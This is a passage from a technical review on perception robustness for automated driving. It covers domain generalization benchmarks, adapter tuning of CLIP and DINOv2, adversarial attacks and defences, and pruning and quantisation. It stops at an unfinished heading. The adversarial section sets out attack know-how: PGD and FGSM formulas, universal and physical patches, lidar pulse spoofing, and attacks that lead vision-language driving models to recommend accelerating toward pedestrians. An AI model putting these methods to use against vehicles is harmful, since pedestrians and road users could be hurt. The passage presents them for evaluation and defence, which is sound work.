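*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled data, tuning both with equal care. Ordinary training did about as well on several image classification datasets. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, because if they are tuned on target images, the target domain is no longer unknown.

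Later work disputed how widely this applies. *SWAD* (Cha and colleagues, 2021) beat ordinary training by averaging a network's weights over many training steps. *OoD-Bench* (Ye and colleagues, 2022) argued that the datasets contain different kinds of shift, so a method can help with one kind but not another.

Results in driving support both sides. In Schwonberg and Gottschalk's figures for networks trained on game images and tested on real streets, all with the same design (ResNet-101) and the same kind of pretraining, scores rise from 39.8% for a 2019 method to 48.0% for the best later one, so specialised training did help. But MoDify reaches 46.8% with little more than swapped colour channels and a schedule that matches difficulty to training progress, and the best method is only 0.9 points better than one from early 2023. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*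 (2026), a report from a bad-weather competition, likewise concludes that a careful training recipe generalises far more reliably than larger and more complex networks.

More varied training data may matter most for detecting pedestrians. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, by Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, summarises a study by Hasan and colleagues that tested detectors across several pedestrian datasets. Specialised pedestrian detectors transferred poorly, and a carefully trained general-purpose detector could beat them. Training first on large, crowded and varied image collections, then on data close to the target, improved results further.

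### Light tuning of large pretrained networks

The largest recent gains come from networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on huge web collections. A standard way to teach such a network a new task without destroying what it learned in pretraining is to freeze its weights and train small additions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of about a million.

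Rein brought this approach to driving segmentation in 2024. It inserts a small set of learnable vectors, called tokens, between the frozen layers. At each layer, it computes how similar the image's features are to each token and uses the result to correct the features before they enter the next layer. Training on the driving images updates only the tokens, the segmentation head and the small parts that apply the corrections.

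Most later methods change where or how the corrections are applied. FADA and SET split the features into frequency components and correct them separately. SoRA, later renamed SoMA, breaks each weight matrix into components and trains only the smallest, on the assumption that the largest hold general knowledge. *GIFT* adjusts the weights mainly by reflections, which preserve the lengths of weight vectors and the angles between them. In the paper's measurements, tuning with GIFT changed the relations between feature channels by 0.081, compared with 0.11 for LoRA. *Rein++* (2025) extends Rein to domain adaptation with unlabelled target images.

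SIFR, the method in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026), runs CLIP and DINOv2 side by side, merges their features and filters out frequencies that seem to carry style. It has the highest average score on the usual test, but it needs two large networks for every image, and the example detector has a time limit of 50 ms.

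### From a computer game to real streets

In the usual test, researchers train a segmentation network on 24,966 rendered images from the game Grand Theft Auto V and test it on real images from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. They map all the labels to 19 shared classes and average the mean IoU over the three real datasets, as *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) explains. The figures here come from Bai and colleagues, except those for SoRA, which come from Schwonberg and Gottschalk.

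| Method | Main idea | Pretrained network | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRPC (2019) | Style randomisation | ResNet | 37.4% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| RobustNet (2021) | Selective whitening | ResNet | 36.6% | 35.2% | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| TLDR (2023) | Styles from photographs | ResNet | 47.6% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| Rein (2024) | Learnable tokens | DINOv2 | 66.4% | 60.4% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
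| SoRA (2025) | Tuning small components | DINOv2 | 71.8% | 61.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| SIFR (2026) | Merging and filtering features | CLIP and DINOv2 | 71.3% | 62.5% | 72.0% | 68.6% |

Rein scores 17 points higher than TLDR, but it also uses a different pretrained network. VLTSeg, which tunes all the weights of another large pretrained network, reaches about 63%, close to Rein. So most of the gain seems to come from the pretraining, with the tuning method adding a few points. Bai and colleagues describe SIFR as the best method on all three datasets, but their comparison omits SoRA, which is better on Cityscapes, and FisherTune, which reaches 63.3% on BDD100K.

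The training images still matter. Even large pretrained networks average no more than 56% on the same real streets when trained on SYNTHIA, a smaller synthetic dataset with a different camera viewpoint and poorer rendering.

For weather, researchers train on Cityscapes, which shows clear days, and test on ACDC. Bai and colleagues report these mean IoU scores:

| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
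|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | 64.3% | 56.0% | 49.8% | 24.3% |
| HGFormer (2023) | 69.9% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 52.7% |
| Rein (2024) | 79.5% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 55.9% |
| FADA (2024) | 80.2% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| SIFR (2026) | 83.7% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 57.9% |

Night-time results have improved by only 2 points since Rein. Training on night images does not solve the problem either. *LiDSeg* (2026), a method designed for efficiency, trains on ACDC itself and still reaches only 54.9–56.0% at night, its weakest condition. *LiDSeg* points out that fog, rain and snow weaken and scatter light in much the same way in all colour channels, which a network can learn to correct. Darkness does not fit this pattern. The example detector's ODD includes streets at night, so the team cannot exclude this condition, the weakest in the table.

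### Does anything remain unseen?

Schwonberg and Gottschalk argue that methods that borrow styles from real photographs get around the problem instead of solving it, because the game-to-street test is supposed to withhold real images. The objection applies at least as strongly to CLIP and DINOv2, which were pretrained on huge web collections that very probably included images of European streets, snow and rain, though not the labels. A high score on Cityscapes may therefore measure how well a network recognises familiar scenes more than how well it handles new ones.

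Pretraining on images of many places helps a car because fewer places are then unfamiliar to the network, but nobody can say which ones still are. Badly degraded images may be another remaining gap. On Cityscapes-C, SoMA raised performance on clean images from the frozen DINOv2's 44.0% to 53.5%, but under Gaussian noise only from 14.5% to 16.4%. People rarely post badly degraded camera images, which may be why web pretraining helps much less with noise.

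A team can test a pretrained network on images it has not seen by recording new drives with its own camera after the pretraining data was collected, and keeping the recordings off the web. The network may still have seen the same streets in other people's photographs, so the team should include places and conditions that few people photograph, such as an industrial estate on a wet winter night.

### Pedestrians in the average

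Mean IoU gives each of the 19 classes the same weight, so "person" and "rider" together make up about a tenth of the score. If a new training method gains 6 points each on trucks, buses and trains but loses 5 points on "person", the mean rises by 0.7 points and the network ranks higher, even though the car would drive worse with it. That rise is five times SIFR's lead over the next-best method in Bai and colleagues' table.

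Robust training can improve most results while making some worse. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested lidar detectors on corrupted data from two driving datasets. Its method improved average precision under corruption in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and class. For pedestrians, with one detector on one dataset, the score fell from 4.19% to 3.87%. The loss is small, and a detector that weak would be useless at either score, but an average over all 12 cases would have hidden the loss.

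Results by class also depend on the weather. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) transferred detectors from Cityscapes to ACDC and found large gains for people and riders in snow, but modest gains across a few classes at night. Scores for rarer classes such as bicycles varied between conditions, possibly because each condition contains so few examples of them.

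A team should therefore compare versions of the example detector on pedestrians alone, separately by day, in rain and at night, and reject any version that gets worse in one of these conditions. This takes more data than comparing averages. If the team tests each version at night on a different set of 1,000 people, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12% could easily be chance. With 4,000 people in each set, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Testing both versions on the same people reduces the number needed.

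## Adversarial attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network err, unlike an image changed by chance through rain or sensor noise. A detector that copes with heavy noise may still fail on an attacked image that looks unaltered to a person.

### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

A claim that a network withstands attacks means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can alter and wants to achieve. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither but may be able to submit images and see the network's outputs, or may develop the attack on another network and try it on the target.

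Some attackers alter pixel values between the camera and the network, which requires access to the car's electronics. Others change the street scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, or interfere with a sensor from outside the car. A hiding attack makes a real object disappear from the detector's output, so the car could hit and kill a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist, which could make the car brake hard for no reason.

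A usable threat model for the example detector might describe an attacker who can put up one printed 1 m² panel beside the road, does not know the network's weights, and wants the detector to miss a pedestrian at every distance from 40 m down to 19 m.

### Why tiny changes work

Take a network that simply multiplies each input xᵢ, a pixel value between 0 and 1, by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who may move every pixel by at most ε lowers the score most by moving each one against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 2/255 (two of the 255 brightness steps), the fall is

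10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78.

A score of 0.4 (a confidence of 0.60) drops to −0.38 (a confidence of 0.41). Each pixel changes the score very little, but all 10,000 changes go in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.008 if all the weights are equal in magnitude.

Deep networks are not linear, but a linear approximation often works well enough for small changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it in a single step:

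x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the loss for the correct answer y, and its gradient ∇ₓL shows how each pixel affects that loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The attack recomputes the gradient after each step, because the best direction changes as the image changes. The projection Π then resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 on the 0–255 scale stays between 92 and 108.

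### One pattern for many images and networks

FGSM and PGD compute a new change for every image, which is hard to do against a moving car. A universal perturbation is one pattern δ that raises the average loss over many images:

maximise (1/N) Σ L(f(xₙ + δ), yₙ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

*UniAda* (2026) computed adversarial patterns to attack three driving systems that turn images directly into control commands. It targeted steering and acceleration together, and caused steering errors 2.9° to 8.6° larger than the closest rival method did.

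Attackers who lack the network's weights can compute a pattern on a surrogate, a similar network they do have. The pattern may also work on the target network because networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to respond to similar features. Attackers can also estimate the gradient by querying the target network with small random changes to the pattern and checking which ones strengthen the attack. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) needed about 6,000 queries per pattern for this in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*.

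### Stickers, projectors and false echoes

A printed pattern has to work at several distances and angles, in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise its average effect over random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, a method called expectation over transformation.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made networks misclassify road signs by putting simple stickers on them. In a second paper that year, they attacked object detectors and reported a success rate of 63.5% at up to 30 feet. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on the sign recognition of a commercial car.

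Attacks that use light leave less evidence than stickers. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues studied "phantoms", projected images, such as a person on the road, that appear for a split second. In 2024, Sato and colleagues attacked sign recognition with reflections of infrared lasers, which people cannot see.

Lidar measures distance by the time a light pulse takes to return. An attacker can create false points by sending pulses into the sensor. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor emits its own looks like an echo from a surface 15 m away. Interference can also make the sensor miss real echoes, which removes points from real objects.

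An attack that fools a detector often fails to make the car drive unsafely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with published attack patterns and measured how often detectors missed the signs at each distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated driving system with tracking, planning and control. The highest attack success rate was 71.2%, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

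The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and the same detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time on the same measure because it detected nothing beyond 20 m. Other attacks failed at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and one attacked detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Attacks later designed around the car's braking distance raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points.

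### Attacks on cars people can buy

The same research group tested published attacks on commercial vehicles in a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but does not identify the four that were tested. The group tried three hiding attacks, computed each on two surrogate networks, and drove every combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

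| Car | Signs it recognises | Remembers a sign that vanished 60 s ago | Attack combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop and 25 mph limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Overall, 6.7% of the combinations worked, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

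The team discovered the memory by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three cars still displayed or acted on the sign. To beat such a car, a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate at the j-th opportunity, then

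hiding = Π fⱼ and appearing = 1 − Π(1 − fⱼ).

A hiding attack must succeed at every opportunity, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. With five opportunities and a 50% success rate at each, hiding therefore works 3% of the time and appearing 97%. For the three hiding attacks with white-box access, the formula lowers the estimated success rates from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%. It assumes that the opportunities are independent, but missed detections tend to occur together, so the real rate for hiding may be higher.

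Memory alone does not explain the road results, since the only car the attacks fooled had it and the only car without it resisted all six combinations. The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more chances to register the sign. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time.

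The study estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, one of which the team did not test.

The finding offers little reassurance about the example detector, because pedestrians move. A car can store the position of a stop sign, which stays fixed, but a tracker can bridge only a short gap in pedestrian detections before its position estimate becomes useless.

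### Whole driving systems in 2026

Attacks on end-to-end driving systems, which learn to drive directly from sensor data, can target the choice of path itself. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score. Their white-box attack changes the camera image until a dangerous path scores highest. In one test they altered the front camera's pixels by up to 8/255, and in another they digitally pasted a patch onto nearby vehicles. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

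| Planner | Unaltered (pixel test) | Altered pixels | Unaltered (patch test) | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch did much less damage than the pixel changes, because one fixed pattern had to work in every scene. Bouzidi and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", which does not reliably indicate danger. On one recorded drive, a random patch reached 100% on this measure against GTRS-Aug without causing any additional collisions. None of the four planners has an independent safety check after it chooses a path, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one.

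Fernandez and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In the CARLA simulator, they put a 1 m² adversarial pattern on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk. With the pattern in view, the models recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian in 68–73% of frames. Across this scenario and a highway scenario, the models gave the unsafe answer in 73.5–76.0% of frames, up from 3.8–6.3% without an attack.

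One of the models, LeapVAD, still mentioned a pedestrian or a crossing in 48.2% of the crosswalk frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least a sixth of them. The unsafe answers lasted six to eight consecutive sampled frames, taken half a second apart. The study concludes from this that filtering over time would fail, but it did not test such a filter. It also reports no crash rates.

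In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated interference with the cameras of two driving agents while their other sensors kept working. Constant blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser, cut one agent's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. Weaker attacks gave erratic results. One raised the second agent's score to 100, because without an attack that agent had driven so cautiously that it ran out of time. All tests used a single route of 1,130 m, so small differences between attacks mean little.

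Driving models that reason in words can also fail when someone alters their text input. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that such changes can lead to collisions or wrong-lane driving, though the effect depended on the model and the type of incident.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. It teaches the network on attacked images instead of clean ones:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over |x′ − x| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

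The inner part of adversarial training searches for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the loss, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed images. With ten PGD steps, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

The network also gets worse on ordinary images. Madry and colleagues, who established the method in 2018, measured this on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A similar loss would make the example detector less accurate at detecting pedestrians on every drive, while the method would help only under attack.

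Input purification is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the network, for example by smoothing, compressing or regenerating the image. This can also remove a distant pedestrian, and regenerating an image with a diffusion model may take longer than the detector's 50 ms. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing purification defences against patches.

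An attack detector raises an alarm without changing the image. Sahu and colleagues trained one to compare overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, in 0.16 ms each. But the test used the same three attacks as the training, and nobody tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it. The 1,780 clean samples are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they were independent, they would only limit the false-alarm rate to at most about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 images a second.

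Comparing camera data with data from other sensors can expose some attacks, since an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no height in lidar data. An attacker can respond by attacking both sensors. In simulations by Sahu and colleagues, intact lidar did not protect the agents from the effects of blurred cameras.

### Guarantees against patches

Certified defences prove that no patch up to a stated size can succeed on a given image. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, where the network gives the same answer whatever the patch looks like, from certified detection, where any patch that changes the answer also sets off an alarm.

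Many recovery methods classify small regions of the image separately and choose the class with the most votes. Suppose 100 regions produce 62 votes for "pedestrian" and 38 for "background", and a patch can touch at most nine regions. Even if the attacker flips all nine votes, "pedestrian" wins by 53 to 47. With an original vote of 58 to 42, the attacker could win by 51 to 49, so the method gives no guarantee for that image.

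*PatchCensor* (2021) cites a recovery method with a certified accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the other 74% of images, the method either gave a wrong answer or could not certify its answer. *PatchCensor* uses certified detection instead, partly because nobody can recover an object that the patch covers completely.

Object detectors and segmentation networks need their own certified defences against adversarial patches. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs an object detector on masked copies of the image, so that some copies no longer contain the patch. It counts an object as protected if the detector finds even a tiny part of it, which may be enough to trigger braking but not to tell how far away a person is. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) measures certified recall, the share of a class's pixels that the network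 labels correctly and whose labels no patch can change undetected.

The guarantee covers only patches of the assumed number and size. At 10 m, the bus-shelter pattern takes up 5–7% of the image's width and less than 1% of its area, while the experiments in *PatchCensor* used patches of 2.4%. A second poster or a larger billboard could fall outside the guarantee.

### Why defences fell, and how to test one

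Many defences looked strong because their developers tested them with attacks designed for undefended networks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

A purifier that rounds pixel values shows why this kind of defence is weak. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and appears to fail. But the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker who runs the purifier normally and treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient can fool the network as easily as before.

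An adaptive evaluation therefore designs the attack around the defence. An adequate one for the example detector would contain at least these parts:

| Part of the evaluation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Attack the detector and the alarm together, with full knowledge of both | An alarm that recognises only familiar attacks |
| Add attacks that need no gradient | A useless gradient, if these do better than white-box attacks |
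| Raise ε until the attacker can replace the whole image | A faulty attack, if success does not approach 100% |
| Add steps until success stops rising | An attack that stopped too early |
| Average over the defence's random choices | A defence that only adds noise to the gradient |
| Record clean accuracy, false alarms and collisions | A defence that makes everyday driving worse |

The number of attack steps can greatly affect measured robustness. When Bouzidi and colleagues tested the planner GTRS-Aug, its collision rate under attack was 32% after five steps and 61% after 50. Testing with only five steps would have overestimated the planner's robustness.

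Even a good adaptive evaluation shows only that the attacks its designers tried failed. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) uses this point to argue for certificates, which also hold against attacks not yet invented.

### Security problem or safety evidence

Some engineers regard adversarial examples as a vehicle security problem with little bearing on ordinary safety. The failures on the roof of the parking structure support this view, as do the simulated cars that stopped at every sign. None of the attack studies above reports a crash in ordinary traffic, and someone who wants to cause one can remove a stop sign instead. In the linear example, noise of the same size as the chosen change had about a hundredth of the effect, so a weakness to chosen changes is weak evidence of how often chance will cause a failure.

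Others see attacks as a way to find weaknesses that ordinary conditions can also trigger. Yan and Yin connect adversarial examples with the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO 21448 covers. Blur is the clearest example, because a vibrating camera mount or a dirty lens can cause it without an attacker. The random patch is weaker evidence, because it raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 2.2% but had almost no effect on the other three planners.

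Some attacks can change how the whole vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. A limit such as one failure in 10,000 encounters assumes that failures occur by chance, so it does not suit deliberate attacks. One adversarial panel at a crossing could affect every passing car that uses the same network, and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* notes that attackers can easily share a pattern that works.

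To check whether an attack has exposed an ordinary weakness, a team can test the network on new, unaltered scenes, as it would for any suspected systematic weakness. If a striped patch hides pedestrians from the example detector, and the detector also misses more people near ordinary striped awnings or fences, the patch has revealed a safety problem as well as a security one.

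## Pruning and quantising the network for the vehicle

Teams train perception networks on large computers, but the finished detector has to run on a small computer in the car, which shares its limited memory and power among many tasks. Most networks need compression to fit. Compression changes the numbers inside the network, so the compressed network is a different function from the original, and the original's test results do not automatically apply to it.

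The network's speed matters because a late detection can do as much harm as a missed one. The example detector has to report a pedestrian before the distance falls to 19 m, the car's stopping distance. If a slow network delays a report at that distance by 100 ms, the car travels another 1.4 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

In an illustrative latency budget for the 50 ms between images, preparing the image takes 10 ms, the tracker takes 5 ms and the team keeps 5 ms in reserve, which leaves 30 ms for the network. An average of 30 ms is not enough, because a network that usually takes 25 ms but takes 120 ms when another program occupies the memory will skip two images each time.

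### Removing weights and filters

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to contribute least. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole filters (groups of weights that each respond to one pattern) or layers.

A layer with 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 weights has about 590,000 weights. Removing 128 filters halves both the layer's computation and the number of inputs to the next layer. Unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, can remove just as many weights, but most graphics chips multiply numbers in blocks and take as long to process a zero as any other number. Some chips can skip zeros, though often only in a fixed pattern such as two in every four weights. On other hardware, unstructured pruning shrinks the stored file without speeding up the detector.

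The simplest way to choose weights is to remove the smallest. Another is to estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight. In a trained network the loss is roughly flat around each weight w, so the estimate uses the curvature h:

ΔL ≈ ½ · h · w².

Pruning the smallest weights first can raise the loss more than pruning larger ones. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 40 raises the loss by about 0.2, while removing a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.4 raises it by only 0.05.

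In practice, retraining may matter more than how the weights are ranked. *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness* (Varghese, Hümmer et al., 2022) cites evidence that sophisticated rankings bring little or no gain over ranking by weight size. To recover accuracy, the team retrains the remaining weights, either once after pruning or in several rounds of pruning and retraining. When they pruned 30% of a compressed segmentation network, it reached a mean IoU of 68.1% with several rounds and 66.1% with one.

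Ranking filters by loss can undervalue those that matter for safety, because the loss is an average over the training images. If removing a filter raises the loss by 2 on the one image in 1,000 that shows a wheelchair user, the average rises by only 0.002, and the filter appears dispensable.

### Storing numbers in 8 bits

Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with whole numbers of fewer bits, most often 8, which cuts the memory to a quarter and allows fast integer arithmetic. It converts a weight w to an integer q and back with a scale s and a zero point z:

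q = round(w / s) + z, limited to the range 0 to 255

ŵ = s · (q − z)

The scale is the step between neighbouring values, (max − min) / 255, and the zero point is the integer that stands for 0. For weights between −1 and 1, the scale is about 0.008.

One unusually large weight can make the rounding much coarser. If one weight is 8, a symmetric range has to run from −8 to 8, so the step grows to about 0.063 and every weight smaller than about 0.03 in magnitude becomes zero. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about a quarter of them, compared with 3% before.

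Clipping the range to −1 to 1 restores the fine step but stores the 8 as a 1. This adds a squared error of 7² = 49 for that weight and removes about 0.0003 for each of the others, so the total error falls only if more than about 150,000 weights share the range. Even then, the clipped weight may affect the output more than the others do. Giving each filter its own scale avoids having to choose between clipping and a coarse step for every weight, because the coarse step then affects only the 2,304 weights in the outlier's filter.

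The network's intermediate values also need a range. These values change with every image, so the team sets the range by running sample images through the network and recording the values. Engineers call this calibration too, although it is unrelated to calibrating the network's confidence. If all the samples show sunny streets, headlights at night may produce values outside the range.

In the worst case, quantisation can disable a detector completely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of measuring cucumbers with small onboard computers, reports an 8-bit detector that returned no detections because box coordinates and confidences shared one scale. If coordinates run up to 640 pixels, the quantisation step is 2.5, so every confidence between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. The well-known detectors RT-DETR and YOLOv10 also combine coordinates and confidences in this way.

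*Q-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that camera-based 3D detectors for driving also lost up to 58.2% in mean average precision on nuScenes when converted directly to 8 bits. The values that encode position covered a very different range from the image features. Redesigning the position encoding reduced the loss to under 1%, and the 8-bit detector ran twice as fast as the 32-bit version and used a third of the memory. *FQ-PETR* (2025) isolated the cause by quantising only the position encoding, which led to a loss of up to 11.97% with the original design and 1.42% with the new one.

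Teams can also leave sensitive layers at higher precision. In *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026), which used warehouse cameras, extending 8-bit integer quantisation to the attention layers worsened tracking and shortened tracks. These layers were more sensitive to quantisation than the layers that extract image features.

### Training with the rounding

Post-training quantisation converts a finished network in minutes. Quantisation-aware training takes much longer, but it rounds the weights during training so that the network can adapt. Rounding has no useful gradient, as with the defences that round pixel values, and training gets around this just as attackers do. The straight-through estimator uses the rounded weight ŵ to compute the output and ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient:

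∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ.

Training also keeps an unrounded copy of each weight, so small changes add up. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.54 rounds to 0.5. If each training step adds 0.004, the unrounded copy reaches 0.552 after three steps and rounds to 0.6.

Varghese and colleagues compared two quantisation methods on a Cityscapes segmentation network with a mean IoU of 69.8%. The mean IoU fell to 64.4% with post-training quantisation to 8 bits and to 68.0% with quantisation-aware training. Both methods halved the computing time on a server processor.

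Distillation is another way to make a small network. Developers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" network, including its confidences. The student can be designed to suit the car's chip, but it may also copy the teacher's mistakes. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) combines distillation with 8-bit quantisation.

### What 8 bits cost a detector

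In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on everyday photographs, using a desktop graphics card. The values for precision under noise in this table are calculated from the relative losses they report for medium noise.

| Detector size | Time per image at 32 / 16 / 8 bits | Average precision at 32 / 8 bits | Under noise at 32 / 8 bits |
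|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 3.8 / 2.2 / 2.6 ms | 40.5% / 33.3% | 16.5% / 13.1% |
| Small | 8.6 / 3.5 / 4.0 ms | 47.6% / 41.1% | 25.2% / 21.5% |
| Medium | 20.5 / 6.3 / 6.9 ms | 52.3% / 48.5% | 35.7% / 31.0% |
| Large | 30.3 / 10.2 / 11.5 ms | 53.5% / 50.8% | 37.6% / 35.6% |
| Extra-large | 61.3 / 18.2 / 18.4 ms | 55.1% / 52.0% | 40.1% / 34.0% |

The paper reports the greatest speed-up for the 8-bit versions, but in its own measurements the 16-bit versions were faster at every size and lost almost no accuracy. The large detector at 16 bits was also faster than the extra-large one at 8 bits and performed better on both clean and noisy images. A team should therefore try a smaller network at 16 bits before accepting the loss of accuracy at 8 bits. The results may differ on chips with faster integer arithmetic.

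Karimov and colleagues also tried setting the quantisation ranges with a sample of half clean and half degraded images. This made little difference for most detector sizes. For the extra-large detector, it raised average precision under noise from 34.0% to 36.2% but lowered it on clean images from 52.0% to 50.3%.

### Losses on rare classes and hard images

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group of people. Suppose a test contains 100,000 pedestrians, 200 of them wheelchair users. If the original detector misses 30 of the wheelchair users and the compressed one misses 120, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

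In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues were the first to study this effect systematically. They trained 30 image classifiers for each setting and tested whether accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed by more or less than the average.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
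| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone, so the results for 16-bit numbers and 30% pruning are little evidence of a real effect. The effect of heavy pruning is far too large to be due to chance. The losses were also concentrated in fewer classes than the gains, so the average stayed good while those few classes got worse.

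Hooker and colleagues then selected the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer. The unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Some of the apparent damage from pruning reflects poor data, since people judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images and 9% of the others. A team can also compare the networks' answers on unlabelled recordings.

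*Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* found that methods for handling class imbalance significantly improved the accuracy of pruned object detectors on the worst-detected class.

### Why studies disagree about robustness

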